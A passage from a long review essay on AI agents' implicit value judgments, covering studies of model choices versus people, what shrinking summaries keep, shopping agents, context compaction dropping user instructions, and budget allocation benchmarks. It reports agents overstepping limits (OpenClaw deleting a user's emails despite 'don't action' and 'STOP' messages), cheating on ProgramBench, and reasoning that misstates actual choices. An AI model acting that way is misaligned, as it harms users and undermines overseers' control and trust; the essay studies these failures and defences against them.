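| Summarise an article about a headset in 60 words | 66–72% kept the point about privacy | 51% (Llama 2) to 100% (three models) |
| Shorten some research findings to 50 words | 80–83% kept users' worries about hateful messages | 85% (Llama 2) to 96–100% (the rest) |

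The email result, in which people put work first and models made more room for friends, may reflect the task's design as well as a difference in values. The coffee invitation was the first email in the list, which may explain part of its high ranking. When Arunasalam and colleagues reordered the options in two multiple-choice tasks, all six models' choices changed substantially. The instructions also asked about urgency, and the invitation mentioned next week, so some models may have treated it as pressing.

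In the budget task, skill and values are hard to separate. Three of the models either failed to save the full $200 or declined to give financial advice. Leaving the rent unchanged may also reflect a reasonable belief that tenants can't reduce it at will.

For the businessperson's accolades, no model mentioned the volunteering at a homeless shelter or the $500,000 donation to a religious organisation. But most models mentioned the job applicant's volunteering at an animal rescue more often than people did, so a low weight on volunteering alone can't explain both results.

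The format of the two tasks offers a better explanation. The list of accolades contained seven business achievements, enough to fill all five places. The applicant's profile was a paragraph of about 100 words that the model had to halve, and roughly a quarter of it described the volunteering. Shortening every part evenly would have kept some mention of the volunteering. So what an agent selects from a list may not reliably predict what it keeps when it condenses a passage.

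Arunasalam and colleagues also varied the wording and the country, each on two tasks. Three new wordings left most results unchanged. Telling the models they were in the US raised their restaurant tips slightly, but the tips stayed well below the 20% that is usual there. Naming Japan lowered the tips only slightly, even though people there consider tipping rude. Changing the order of options had a much larger effect, but no order brought the models' choices close to people's.

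The percentages describe six models from 2023 and 2024 that their developers have since replaced. The method is still useful, and anyone can give the same tasks to a current agent because Arunasalam and colleagues released their data and code.

### What a shrinking summary keeps

Another way to measure what a model treats as important is to ask it for shorter and shorter summaries. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, had 13 models summarise documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. They reasoned that a model should drop the least important information first. The documents were abstracts of medical trials, reviews of earlier work from papers on language technology, discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and transcripts of meetings.

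To measure which information the summaries kept, they had a language model write questions that summaries of each kind of document typically answer, such as which condition a trial treated. Another model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims. A summary's score on a question was the share of these claims that it supported, so a summary that supported three claims out of four scored 0.75.

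The models' summaries of medical trials tended to include the focus of the study and the condition being treated even at ten words, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How often trials report something doesn't fully explain what the models kept. Only about a quarter of the abstracts mentioned side effects, but the summaries of those abstracts continued to cover them fairly consistently.

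A model also selected mostly the same claims each time it summarised a document. Agreement between runs was about 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models from the same family did not consistently agree with each other more than with models from other families. A user who switches to another company's model may therefore get many of the same omissions.

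The models could not report these priorities reliably. When Trienes and colleagues asked the models to rate the importance of each question, the ratings correlated only 0.33 on average with what the models kept in their summaries.

Eighteen experts, including three physicians for the medical trials, rated the same questions from 1 to 5. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.24 with what the models kept. The experts did not agree closely with each other either. Correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.16 for astrophysics to 0.60 for meetings, so no set of summaries could have matched all of them well. The low correlation with the models therefore does not necessarily mean that models have an odd sense of importance.

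A baseline that filled its summaries with randomly chosen text had a correlation of 0.22 with the experts' ratings, almost as high as the models' 0.24. For medical trials, the baseline scored 0.31 and the models averaged 0.25. Some questions probably have answers spread so widely through a document that almost any selection from it will partly answer them. The models did better than the baseline on meetings (0.31 against 0.16), where the experts agreed most. But their overall correlation is too close to the baseline's to reveal much about whether models and experts have similar priorities.

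Individual questions are more informative. All three physicians gave a trial's significant statistical results the top rating of 5, but the models' summaries covered these only enough to imply a rating of 2.5. For the study's implications and recommendations, the models' behaviour implied a rating of 4.6, while the physicians' average was only 2. Two of the physicians thought that readers should work these out for themselves. A doctor using such a summary would get the researchers' advice but less of the evidence needed to judge it. Giving priority to the advice is a value judgment because it favours a quick answer over the reader's ability to check it, and some readers would prefer the quick answer.

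In journalism, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) also used experts as the standard in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*. They told models which qualities make a story newsworthy, such as timeliness and impact, and had the models rate possible stories. The models' ratings were within one point of the experts' up to 92% of the time, but the models consistently struggled with finer judgments that required knowledge of a particular beat. The models would therefore be more useful for discarding obvious noise than for choosing between two plausible stories.

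Trienes and colleagues warn that their expert ratings are not a gold standard, because people may not write summaries the way their ratings suggest. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing summaries people had written with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human judges ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of document. The judges found the human summaries more informative, although those by GPT and Claude read more smoothly.

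The models' summaries also followed the order of the source more closely than people's did, and compressed it less. This fits the explanation given for the job applicant's volunteering, that models shorten a text throughout while people more often decide what to leave out. Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation directly. If it is right, an agent's notes may give too much space to whatever a page discusses at length, regardless of what the user needs.

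### Shopping without instructions

Summaries show what a model keeps from a text, but many agents also act on what they find. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, studied agents that operate websites by clicking and typing as a person would. They built copies of six kinds of site, including a shop, a restaurant guide and a flight-booking service, and gave four agents 14 tasks such as buying milk or renting a car. In most runs the instructions named one of the user's values or preferences, but in 55 completed runs they named none, so the agents relied on their defaults.

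Without such guidance, the agents tended to choose products with low prices, and products with high ratings or bestseller badges. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call these tendencies frugality and conformity. On a scale ranking the available products by price from 0 (cheapest) to 100 (most expensive), the agents' average purchase was at 28 for milk, 9 for headphones and 42 for shoes. The agents often mentioned affordability in their written reasoning, and they often relied on ratings when price was not a clear guide.

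This evidence is only suggestive, because the 55 runs covered 14 tasks and four agents, or about one run per combination, so each average price is based on only a few purchases. GPT-4o-mini had also reordered the search results by its estimate of relevance. If that ranking happened to put cheap products first, an agent that simply took one of the first results would look frugal.

"Frugality" may also be the wrong name for the habit. Even when the instructions asked for frugality, agents consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, although comparable headphones without a badge cost less. An agent that looks for discounts instead of comparing prices will save its user less money, and a shop can exploit it by adding badges.

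The agents' reasoning did not always reveal such habits. Some agents told to respect tradition wrote that they would look for a family-owned or long-established café, then filtered for places with more than four stars and took the first one. Others wrote about the environment and then chose the product with the larger discount. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought these agents were following the user's values.

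Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their results can't show whether people would have bought more expensive milk. Cherep and colleagues included one in their experiment with two product pages. Thirty people each made 50 choices between the same pairs of products that the models saw. People were 9.4 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it was the cheaper of the two, and about 5 points more likely when it had the higher rating. Such features often affected the models' choices several times as much.

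These figures suggest that models respond to such features more strongly than people do, but an average over 30 people can hide large differences between them. If three of them always bought the cheaper product and the other 27 ignored price, the average effect would be 10 points, though no individual's effect would be 10 points. Repeated runs of one model are more like one shopper facing the same choice repeatedly than like a crowd of different shoppers. It would be fairer to estimate each person's response to price separately and check whether the model's response is unusual among them.

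### The average person is not the user

The 30-task study also compares 100 runs of one model with 100 different people, who agreed little with one another. Arunasalam and colleagues measured the people's agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.14 on the 22 tasks whose answers fell into categories.

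When people disagree this much, matching their distribution can make an assistant worse. One task was to buy batteries, for $12.50 from a shop that sold its customers' data or $15 from one that didn't. Every model always chose the more private shop, as did 70% of people, and the study counts all six models as different from people. Suppose, though, that the crowdworkers had been the models' users. A model that always chose the private shop would have given 70% of them what they would have chosen themselves. A model that copied the human distribution perfectly, by choosing the private shop at random 70% of the time, would have satisfied only

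$$0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58,$$

or 58% of them. It would have sent some people who cared about privacy to the cheaper shop, and charged others extra for privacy they didn't want.

The fruit basket is different because five of the models usually made the choice that most people rejected. A model that never bought from the farmers' market would have gone against the wishes of 76% of these users. For someone choosing an assistant, the number of users who would object to its usual choice matters more than whether its distribution of choices differs from the users' distribution.

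Neither figure would show what a particular user wants. Arunasalam and colleagues themselves say that if 60% of people would choose the greener product, an assistant should find out whether its own user is one of them, not choose it 60% of the time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that when users form distinct groups, a model trained on their combined preferences may end up between the groups and suit none of them. For example, if half of an agent's users want a one-page report and half want twenty pages, a ten-page report will satisfy neither group. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that people often attach conditions to their preferences, such as accepting a behaviour only if they have requested it. A record of which of two answers they preferred doesn't include those conditions.

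The overall distribution of choices still matters to people other than the user. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared human shoppers with agents that simulated them, and found that 45% of the agents' selections were duplicates, compared with 23% of the people's. If millions of people delegate their shopping to similar agents, many sellers could lose customers. No single user would have reason to notice, since each might be happy with a popular product.

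The crowdworkers' answers may also not reflect what they would really do, since nobody had to pay for the fruit basket or the batteries. Arunasalam and colleagues acknowledge that the ethical side of many tasks was probably obvious, which may have led people to choose whatever seemed most virtuous. If they had been spending their own money, fewer than 76% might have paid $5 extra at the farmers' market, and the five models that chose the chain store would then look less unusual.

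Judging whether a model's difference from people is an error requires a further standard, such as the score in a game. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested models on a game that researchers had earlier given to people. The player chooses between baskets of prizes and can spend two points to reveal how many prizes of one kind a basket holds. In the version without hints, people earned about 161 points. GPT-4o Mini often revealed far too much and earned 143, while GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose without revealing anything and earned 147. Both scored below the 150 that random choice would earn, so their habits were plainly mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also revealed a different amount of information from people, but it earned 163, about the same as they did. People fell short of the 184 that perfect play would have earned, so a model that copied them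 exactly would also have copied their mistakes.

Real work is seldom scored, but some differences between how agents and people do it are still easy to judge. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared 48 human workers with four agent systems on 16 work tasks. The agents tended to write code even for visual jobs such as design, where people worked by eye. That difference might not matter to a client who gets a good poster. The agents also sometimes fabricated material, which would be wrong even if most human workers did it.

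## Studies of what agents lose when they summarise their own work

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting emails without its user's approval. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running the open-source program on her Mac mini. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident. She had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete from her inbox, but "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction of the agent's history into a summary, and in Yue's words "it lost my original instruction". She typed "Do not do that" and later "STOP OPENCLAW" on her phone, but the agent continued until she ran to the computer.

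Yue gave that explanation herself and did not present it as complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she wrote that she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find but might have missed one, and that she hadn't worked that part out. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she pointed it at this inbox, so it may have extended that job to this inbox. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent kept going after she sent new messages telling it to stop.

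Researchers have since compared agents' summaries with the histories they replaced, counted the missing instructions, and checked whether agents then behave differently.

### How compaction works

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition that triggers compaction as

$$\ell(H)\ge\alpha L_{\max},$$

where $\ell(H)$ is the length of the history in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the size of the context window and $\alpha$ is a fraction that the harness sets. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual fraction at 90% to 95%. With a window of 200,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.9$, compaction would begin at 180,000. In the usual sequence, which *Slipstream* (2026) describes, the agent pauses, a language model writes a summary, the summary replaces the history, and the agent resumes. The model that writes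 the summary is often the one doing the task.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, summarising shrank histories of about 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. The length of the summary barely depended on the length of the history. One model wrote about 530 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and about 630 for one of 100,000, leaving nearly the same space for ten times as much material.

Choosing what goes into that space is an unusually hard judgment of relevance because, as *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out, the agent has to select content before the rest of the session is known. Suppose the traveller going to Lisbon began by telling the agent not to book anything until a colleague had agreed to the price. After an hour of comparing hotels, the agent might write a summary that lists the three best hotels, gives booking as the next step, and omits the condition. Under the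 inductive risk rule for dropping items, the agent would be acting as though the condition were unlikely to matter or losing it would do little harm.

Engineers make part of this judgment when they write the instructions for the summary. One prompt from Anthropic's documentation covers anything helpful for continuing the task, including its state, the next steps and what the agent has learned, but doesn't mention rules. The prompt for OpenAI's Codex, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, lists constraints and user preferences among the things to include. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a section for them. If Yue's agent ran with that prompt, its summary had a section for her instruction.

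### Three rules in a programming task

Salle and colleagues studied programming agents on ProgramBench, a test in which the agent receives a finished program that it can run but not read, and has to write source code that behaves the same way. To prevent cheating, the task prompt forbids the agent from copying the original program, wrapping it instead of writing its own implementation, or using the internet. These rules appear once, at the start. Compaction removes them along with everything else, so afterwards they are in the agent's context only if the summary repeats them.

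A separate language model checked whether each summary kept each rule. One of the researchers labelled 110 of the summaries without seeing the model's labels, and most of the labels matched. Where they differed, the model had usually counted a lost rule as kept, so the true losses are probably slightly larger than reported.

On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so there is no obvious way to recover a rule once it has been left out. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "summarization drift" for the loss of rarely mentioned details over repeated summaries, and a rule that the user stated once is one such detail.

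The losses slowed, however. The first summary kept about 69% of the rules. If every later summary had kept 69% of what it received, fewer than 3% of the rules would have remained by the tenth, but about 36% remained. A rule that makes it into one summary seems to have a good chance of making it into the next.

These averages hide large differences between models, although all three worked in the same harness with the same summary prompt.

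| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

The differences between models also explain part of the rise over time, because the late summaries come mainly from the two models that leave out the most. When Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens, Claude compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times.

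These losses did not show up in the benchmark scores. Compacting earlier or later made no clear difference to how well Claude and GPT-5.4 did the task, because the agents could reread their code from disk and the tests checked only whether the code worked.

### Instructions from real users

A benchmark fixes its goal at the start, but people add instructions as they go, so Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a dataset of people's work with coding agents. A language model listed the instructions still in force just before a compaction, 269 in all, and checked which of them the next summary conveyed. The summaries conveyed 81% of them.

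How often they omitted an instruction depended heavily on its type. They omitted 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe something to build, such as a warning that should appear under certain conditions. They omitted 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a particular file alone. A stricter second judge, a model from a different company, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19% but found the same gap between feature requirements and the other two types.

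It would be natural to blame the prompt, but the one in the ProgramBench runs had explicitly asked for constraints "that should persist". (The real sessions took place in a different harness, Claude Code.)

Besides rules, summaries can lose warnings about evidence. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested whether the label "unverified" survived when five small models compressed an agent's memory. After one round, 60% to 100% of the notes had lost the label, depending on the model. These figures are upper limits on how many warnings were lost, because a note can express doubt in other words. Two stronger models that read the notes for meaning found less loss. When the warning is lost, an agent that recorded "free cancellation, unverified" for a Lisbon hotel could later report free cancellation as a fact.

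### Planting rules in long histories

In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, including using metric units, searching the web before every answer and never opening files in a confidential folder. They inserted one constraint at a time near the start of a long record of chat, tool use or online research, compacted the record, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the result still contained the constraint. Across eight ways of compacting and three kinds of record, 17% of the constraints survived on average, with individual combinations ranging from 0% to 98%.

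The researchers changed one thing at a time and kept the rest of each record the same. An instruction's position had a large effect. When gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, summarised records of tool use with the Pi prompt, it kept 36% of instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the instruction's distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the very end. When they halved the length of the record, the model kept 59% of instructions from the start, while the share it kept from the end hardly changed.

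This is a bad way to choose what to keep, because people often state their most important conditions first. Users can partly compensate. In one comparison, introducing an instruction as an important constraint raised retention from 24% to 38%. Repeating the instruction also helped, though repetitions beyond about ten added little.

Constraints about process survived least often of the five types, which agrees with the results from real coding sessions. Preferences between equally good answers, such as metric over imperial units, tended to survive most often, but even the best-performing open-weight set-up kept only 36% of them.

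Planted instructions might be easier to lose than real ones because they are unrelated to the conversation around them. So Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (requests and bug reports for software projects), along with records of agents working on those issues. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

### How 17% and 81% can both be right

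The studies counted different kinds of instructions. More than a third of those that Salle and colleagues examined were features to build, which any account of progress is likely to mention. The planted instructions included no features. This difference explains only part of the gap, because even process instructions survived 64% of the time in the real coding sessions.

The choice of summariser probably explains more. The 17% is a simple average over 24 combinations of method and record, six of which involve no written summary. One method keeps only the last five turns of the conversation and another deletes individual words, and both preserved almost nothing. The open-weight models average about 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini averages about 50%. Wang and colleagues would have reported a much higher figure if they had tested more models like GPT-5.4-mini and fewer small ones.

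The planted instructions were also hard to retain because they came some 100,000 tokens before the summary. Each chat record joined about 128 separate conversations, and a summariser might reasonably have assumed that a rule from the first no longer applied. In the coding sessions, the instructions were about the current work and could have come at any point. The judge of the coding sessions also accepted a summary that clearly implied an instruction, whereas the judge of the planted instructions required the summary to include it as an instruction.

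Neither number applies to AI agents in general. The results from real sessions are the better guide for someone using a leading coding agent. They suggest that about a third of instructions on how to work or what to leave alone may be missing from the next summary.

### What agents do without the rule

A missing rule matters only if the agent later has a chance to break it. Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b, the Pi prompt and an inbox of 460 emails. The agent had to suggest deletions but not make them. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions, prompted only by phrases such as "keep going".

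The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because an agent that has just started reading an inbox has less reason to delete anything than one that is nearly finished. A third set of 100 sessions provides a better comparison. These sessions started from the same summaries and the same inbox but repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the number with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The missing instruction therefore caused many of the deletions but not all. Agents also break rules that are still in view, which is a separate problem.

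In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then some routine work, then a request that would break the rule. The models never broke the rule when they had the full history in view, but they broke it 30% of the time after a single compaction. Models that had never received the rule carried out the request 47% of the time, so compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

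Violations rose most for rules that a model could not have guessed. They rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 for rules that models tend to follow unprompted, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 trials for each pairing. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM-5.1's. An agent that seems careless about rules may therefore follow them if the summary includes them. In the most direct test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary lacked it and never when Chen edited the summary to restore it.

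Compaction causes trouble less often in practice than in these tests, because every test ends with a request to do something forbidden and Chen deliberately used very short summaries. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

Salle and colleagues looked for the same effect in tasks that weren't designed to provoke it, and found a much smaller one. The table compares how often agents in each study broke a rule when the summary still contained it and when it did not.

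| Setting | Rule in the summary | Rule missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox (Wang and colleagues) | 2 of 25 sessions (8%) | 28 of 75 sessions (37%) |
| Workplace rules (Chen) | 0% of 18 trials | 40% of 63 trials |
| ProgramBench (Salle and colleagues) | 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) | 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) |
| Real coding sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 26 of 137 instructions (19%) | 7 of 24 instructions (29%) |

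The difference is in the same direction in all four rows, but in the last two it could easily be due to chance. In the real coding sessions, half of the dropped instructions that the researchers followed up never became relevant again, and the table leaves those out. The inbox figures are based on only 20 summaries, each used in five sessions.

On ProgramBench, lost rules can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 began cheating. In 10 of the 12 runs in which it broke a rule, it first did so before any compaction, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. Salle and colleagues state in their main results that cheating began before the first compaction, but their breakdown supports this only for Claude. GPT-5.4 broke a rule before the first compaction in 1 of its 11 runs with violations, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of its 10. These two models mostly committed their first violations after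 a summary had dropped the relevant rule. This timing doesn't prove that losing the rule caused the violation, because both models drop most of the rules at almost every compaction, so nearly anything they do late in a run follows such a loss.

### Why rules drop out

Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue. An agent can continue without its standing instructions, though not necessarily in the way the user wanted. Some evidence supports their explanation. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt asking for every standing instruction, retention in the chat records rose from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. The stated purpose of a summary therefore affects what goes into it, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most of the instructions still disappeared.

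Salle and colleagues also note that an agent can recover what it is building from its files, but cannot recover a rule that exists only in the conversation once the summary omits it. This explains why benchmark scores hold up so well. It is a less convincing explanation of why summaries favour what is already in the files, because a summariser that took account of the files would use its few hundred words for what they lack. The files may instead affect the summaries indirectly. An agent that keeps opening and editing its code mentions the features repeatedly, and repetition improves an instruction's chances of surviving, whereas the agent may obey a rule against touching a folder without ever mentioning it.

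A third possibility is that some models give rules less weight. The best evidence for this is the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the same prompt and task, along with Chen's finding that the choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. A difference in skill could also explain the gap. GPT-5.3-Codex was the oldest model in the comparison and had the smallest context window, and Salle and colleagues couldn't tell whether newer models write better summaries or have had more practice at resuming from them.

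Training may also teach models to leave rules out. *RECAP* (2026) trains agents in a set-up where the original task prompt stays in place after compaction, so repeating its rules in the summary would waste space. *AMBER* (2026), which trains agents to use the web, counts it as an error when an agent's memory restates the goal or its constraints. These choices are sensible if the harness keeps the rules elsewhere, but a model that learned to omit them would lose them in a harness that keeps only the summary. The incentive model predicts a similar effect from any training that scores only the finished product.

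Forgetting Yue's instruction was not strictly an implicit value judgment, because she had not left the matter open and no sensible user would want an agent to forget it. Users do leave open which of their many instructions should survive when a long session is summarised in a few hundred words. A model that regularly keeps instructions about features and drops those about working methods favours finishing the product over making it the way the user asked. Someone with a deadline in an hour might agree with that choice, but a programmer who wanted to review each phase would not.

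### Keeping the rules outside the summary

The obvious remedy is to store the rules separately and reinsert them after every compaction, which Chen calls constraint pinning. In Chen's tests, this took about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30% to 0%. However, the tests specified in advance which text was the rule, while a system handling an ordinary conversation would have to identify it first.

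Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and list any instructions meant to last beyond the current request. The harness attached this list after the summary. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the planted instructions, depending on the kind of record, compared with 1% to 12% for the compacted text alone.

To find out whether this changed behaviour, they gave a model questions with two possible answers, one of which followed the instruction. Guessing would score about 50%. With the compacted text alone, models chose the right answer about 54% of the time, and with the list they did so 93% to 96% of the time. To allow for right answers that a model would have given anyway, Wang and colleagues define effective retention as

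$$\mathrm{ER}=\frac{\bar c_{\text{comp}}-\bar c_{\text{full}}}{\bar c_{\text{ub}}-\bar c_{\text{full}}}.$$

Here $\bar c_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of right answers after compaction, $\bar c_{\text{full}}$ the share when the history never contained the instruction, and $\bar c_{\text{ub}}$ the share when the instruction comes straight after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on tool-use records, these were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, so compaction preserved $14.6/52.3$, or about 28%, of the instruction's possible effect.

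When the model saw the complete history, with the instruction at the start and no compaction, it chose the right answer 65.1% of the time, which gives only 36% by the same formula. Most of the instruction's influence was therefore lost before any summarising. Pinning not only undoes the damage from compaction but also moves the rule to the end of the text, where the model is more likely to act on it.

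Users can get some of this benefit without a special tool by putting a rule where compaction won't remove it. Chen delivered the same rules through different channels and found no increase in violations when they were in the system message, which the harness places before the conversation and preserves. Violations rose by 50 points when the rules came in a user's instruction, by 45 when they came in a memory entry and by 33 when they came in a tool's output. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenClaw has a memory file whose contents survive compaction, and the agent wrote Yue's rule into it after the damage. A stored rule presumably helps only if the harness reloads it after each compaction, since Chen's memory entries were part of the history that the summary replaced.

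Deciding what belongs on a list of rules also requires judgments of relevance. Qwen3.5-9B is instructed to discard doubtful cases and to consider only what the user writes, so it would miss a spending limit in a policy document that the agent had opened. It found 88% of constraints on actions, such as not sending emails, which was its lowest rate for any type, and 97% of preferences, such as using metric units. Losing a rule against sending emails can do far more harm than losing a preference for metric units. The procedure also adds instructions without removing any, so if a traveller first insists on approving every booking and later tells the agent to go ahead, the agent may be left with both instructions.

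An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. In one of the 13 inbox sessions where the agent deleted emails despite the reminder, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. The tool didn't require separate approval. A harness that blocked every deletion until the user pressed a button would have prevented this, whatever the summary contained.

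## Tests of how agents divide limited effort

An agent can neglect a goal that is still in its context by working on something else. Researchers study this by giving an agent several jobs and one shared budget, such as a fixed number of tool calls. An agent that leaves a job undone may rank that job below the rest, or it may have planned badly and run out of budget before reaching it. The user gets the same unfinished work either way, but stating priorities more clearly would help only in the first case.

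### Six problems, one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) consists of 150 contests of six problems each, divided equally between mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order and without difficulty labels. Models earned one point per correct answer. They were told to aim for the highest total and could leave problems blank. In one version, models had no tools and a limited number of tokens. In the other, they worked as agents with a limited number of actions, such as compiling or running code, but thinking and saving answers did not count towards the limit. Each model's limit was 20% or 80% of what it had used without one.

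To estimate what a better division could achieve, the researchers also ran each model on every problem alone, five times at each of five budget levels. Let $q_p(\ell)$ be the share of those runs that solved problem $p$ at level $\ell$, and $b(\ell)$ the cost of that level. The benchmark's "oracle" is a calculation that assigns each problem a level, possibly zero, so as to get the highest expected score from the total budget $B$:

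$$\text{Oracle}=\max_{\ell_1,\dots,\ell_6}\ \sum_{p=1}^{6} q_p(\ell_p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{p=1}^{6} b(\ell_p)\le B.$$

The oracle beat the model in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting, and tied in the other. Without tools, the average gap was 1.16 correct answers out of six.

The oracle is a hard standard to match because it uses results that no model could have known in advance. Luck also inflates its score, because it picks the levels at which five runs happened to go best and then counts those same runs. The only tie came when Claude Opus 4.8 matched the oracle on mathematics under the tighter budget. This is less impressive than it looks because that budget was a single action, which left almost nothing to divide.

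Wang and colleagues also compared the models' own division of the budget with an equal split. Without tools and with the 80% budget, the equal split did better for at least three of the six models (the paper gives both three and four). The comparison favours the equal split because it counts a problem as solved if any of 25 solo attempts succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

The order of the problems provides firmer evidence. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budget levels. Under the tighter budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of a model's output, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 16.7%. The researchers had shuffled the problems, so the first was no easier or more valuable on average than the last. Prompt length explains little of the drop in accuracy, because two models asked to solve just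 one problem scored only 1.1 percentage points lower on average when the prompt contained all six than when it contained that problem alone. The models put more effort into whichever problem came first, which reflects poor planning rather than a ranking of goals.

### Ten actions on one problem

In one programming contest, DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions for six problems. It wrote, "I have 10 counted steps. Let me start with Problem C." It spent the first five actions writing and rewriting a program, and the next three fixing errors in creating and compiling the file. The ninth produced a version that compiled, and the tenth tested it on a sample. The program was wrong and the agent hadn't started the other five problems, so it scored 0 out of 6.

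The oracle scored 4. Working alone, the same model had solved problems A, B, D and E in two actions each, eight in total. Even after spending eight actions on C, the agent had enough actions left to try one of them. Starting with C was reasonable because it was in the easy group and the model had once solved it in three actions. But the agent responded to each new error without considering whether its next action would be worth more on another problem, which was a mistake.

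Wang and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and most failures were less extreme. But under the tighter budget, having spent the budget elsewhere was the most common reason that four of the six main models missed problems the oracle had selected, accounting for 42% to 95% of those four models' misses. With more budget, models more often abandoned a problem after partial progress. GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never substantively changed strategy in response to what they observed, while the other four did in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs.

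These failures are hard to explain by how the agents ranked their goals, since the problems were worth the same and the instructions stated the aim. A rule that made agents spend one action on every problem before spending a second on any also recovered some of the lost points, though it gave them no information about which problems were easy or important. In programming, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score from 2.60 to 4.10, GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92 and Hy-3's from 1.00 to 1.56. Its effects in the other subjects were mixed. GLM-5.2's mathematics score fell from 4.48 to 4.04, perhaps because a quick look at a mathematics problem reveals less than a failed compilation does.

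*ZEBRA* (2026) also points to planning as the source of difficulty. It compares two ways of splitting a budget between the phases of a programming job. In one, a language model chooses the split. In the other, a language model estimates how much each phase would gain from more money, and an optimiser calculates the split. With half the usual spending, the optimiser's split kept 94.4% of the original quality, compared with 88.1% for the model's own split. In both cases a model judged what each phase was worth, so the difference probably came from turning those judgments into a plan. *AllocBench* (2026) similarly reports that leading models can allocate a budget in the abstract but fail to do so when deciding whether a reusable tool is worth building.

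### Too little research and too much

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) puts prices on an agent's actions: 18 units for a local keyword search, 22 for reading a document, 70 for a web search, and 260 for a call to a "deep research" tool. In 115 of the tasks, the researchers moved a necessary fact to a source that only deep research could reach. In another 72, an ordinary search found the answer.

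GPT-5.4 attempted the 115 hard tasks with budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. Solving a task took about 322 units, so the two larger budgets were sufficient. GPT-5.4 used deep research in none of the tasks at the lowest budget, one at the middle and three at the highest. It made no tool calls in 64% to 79% of runs.

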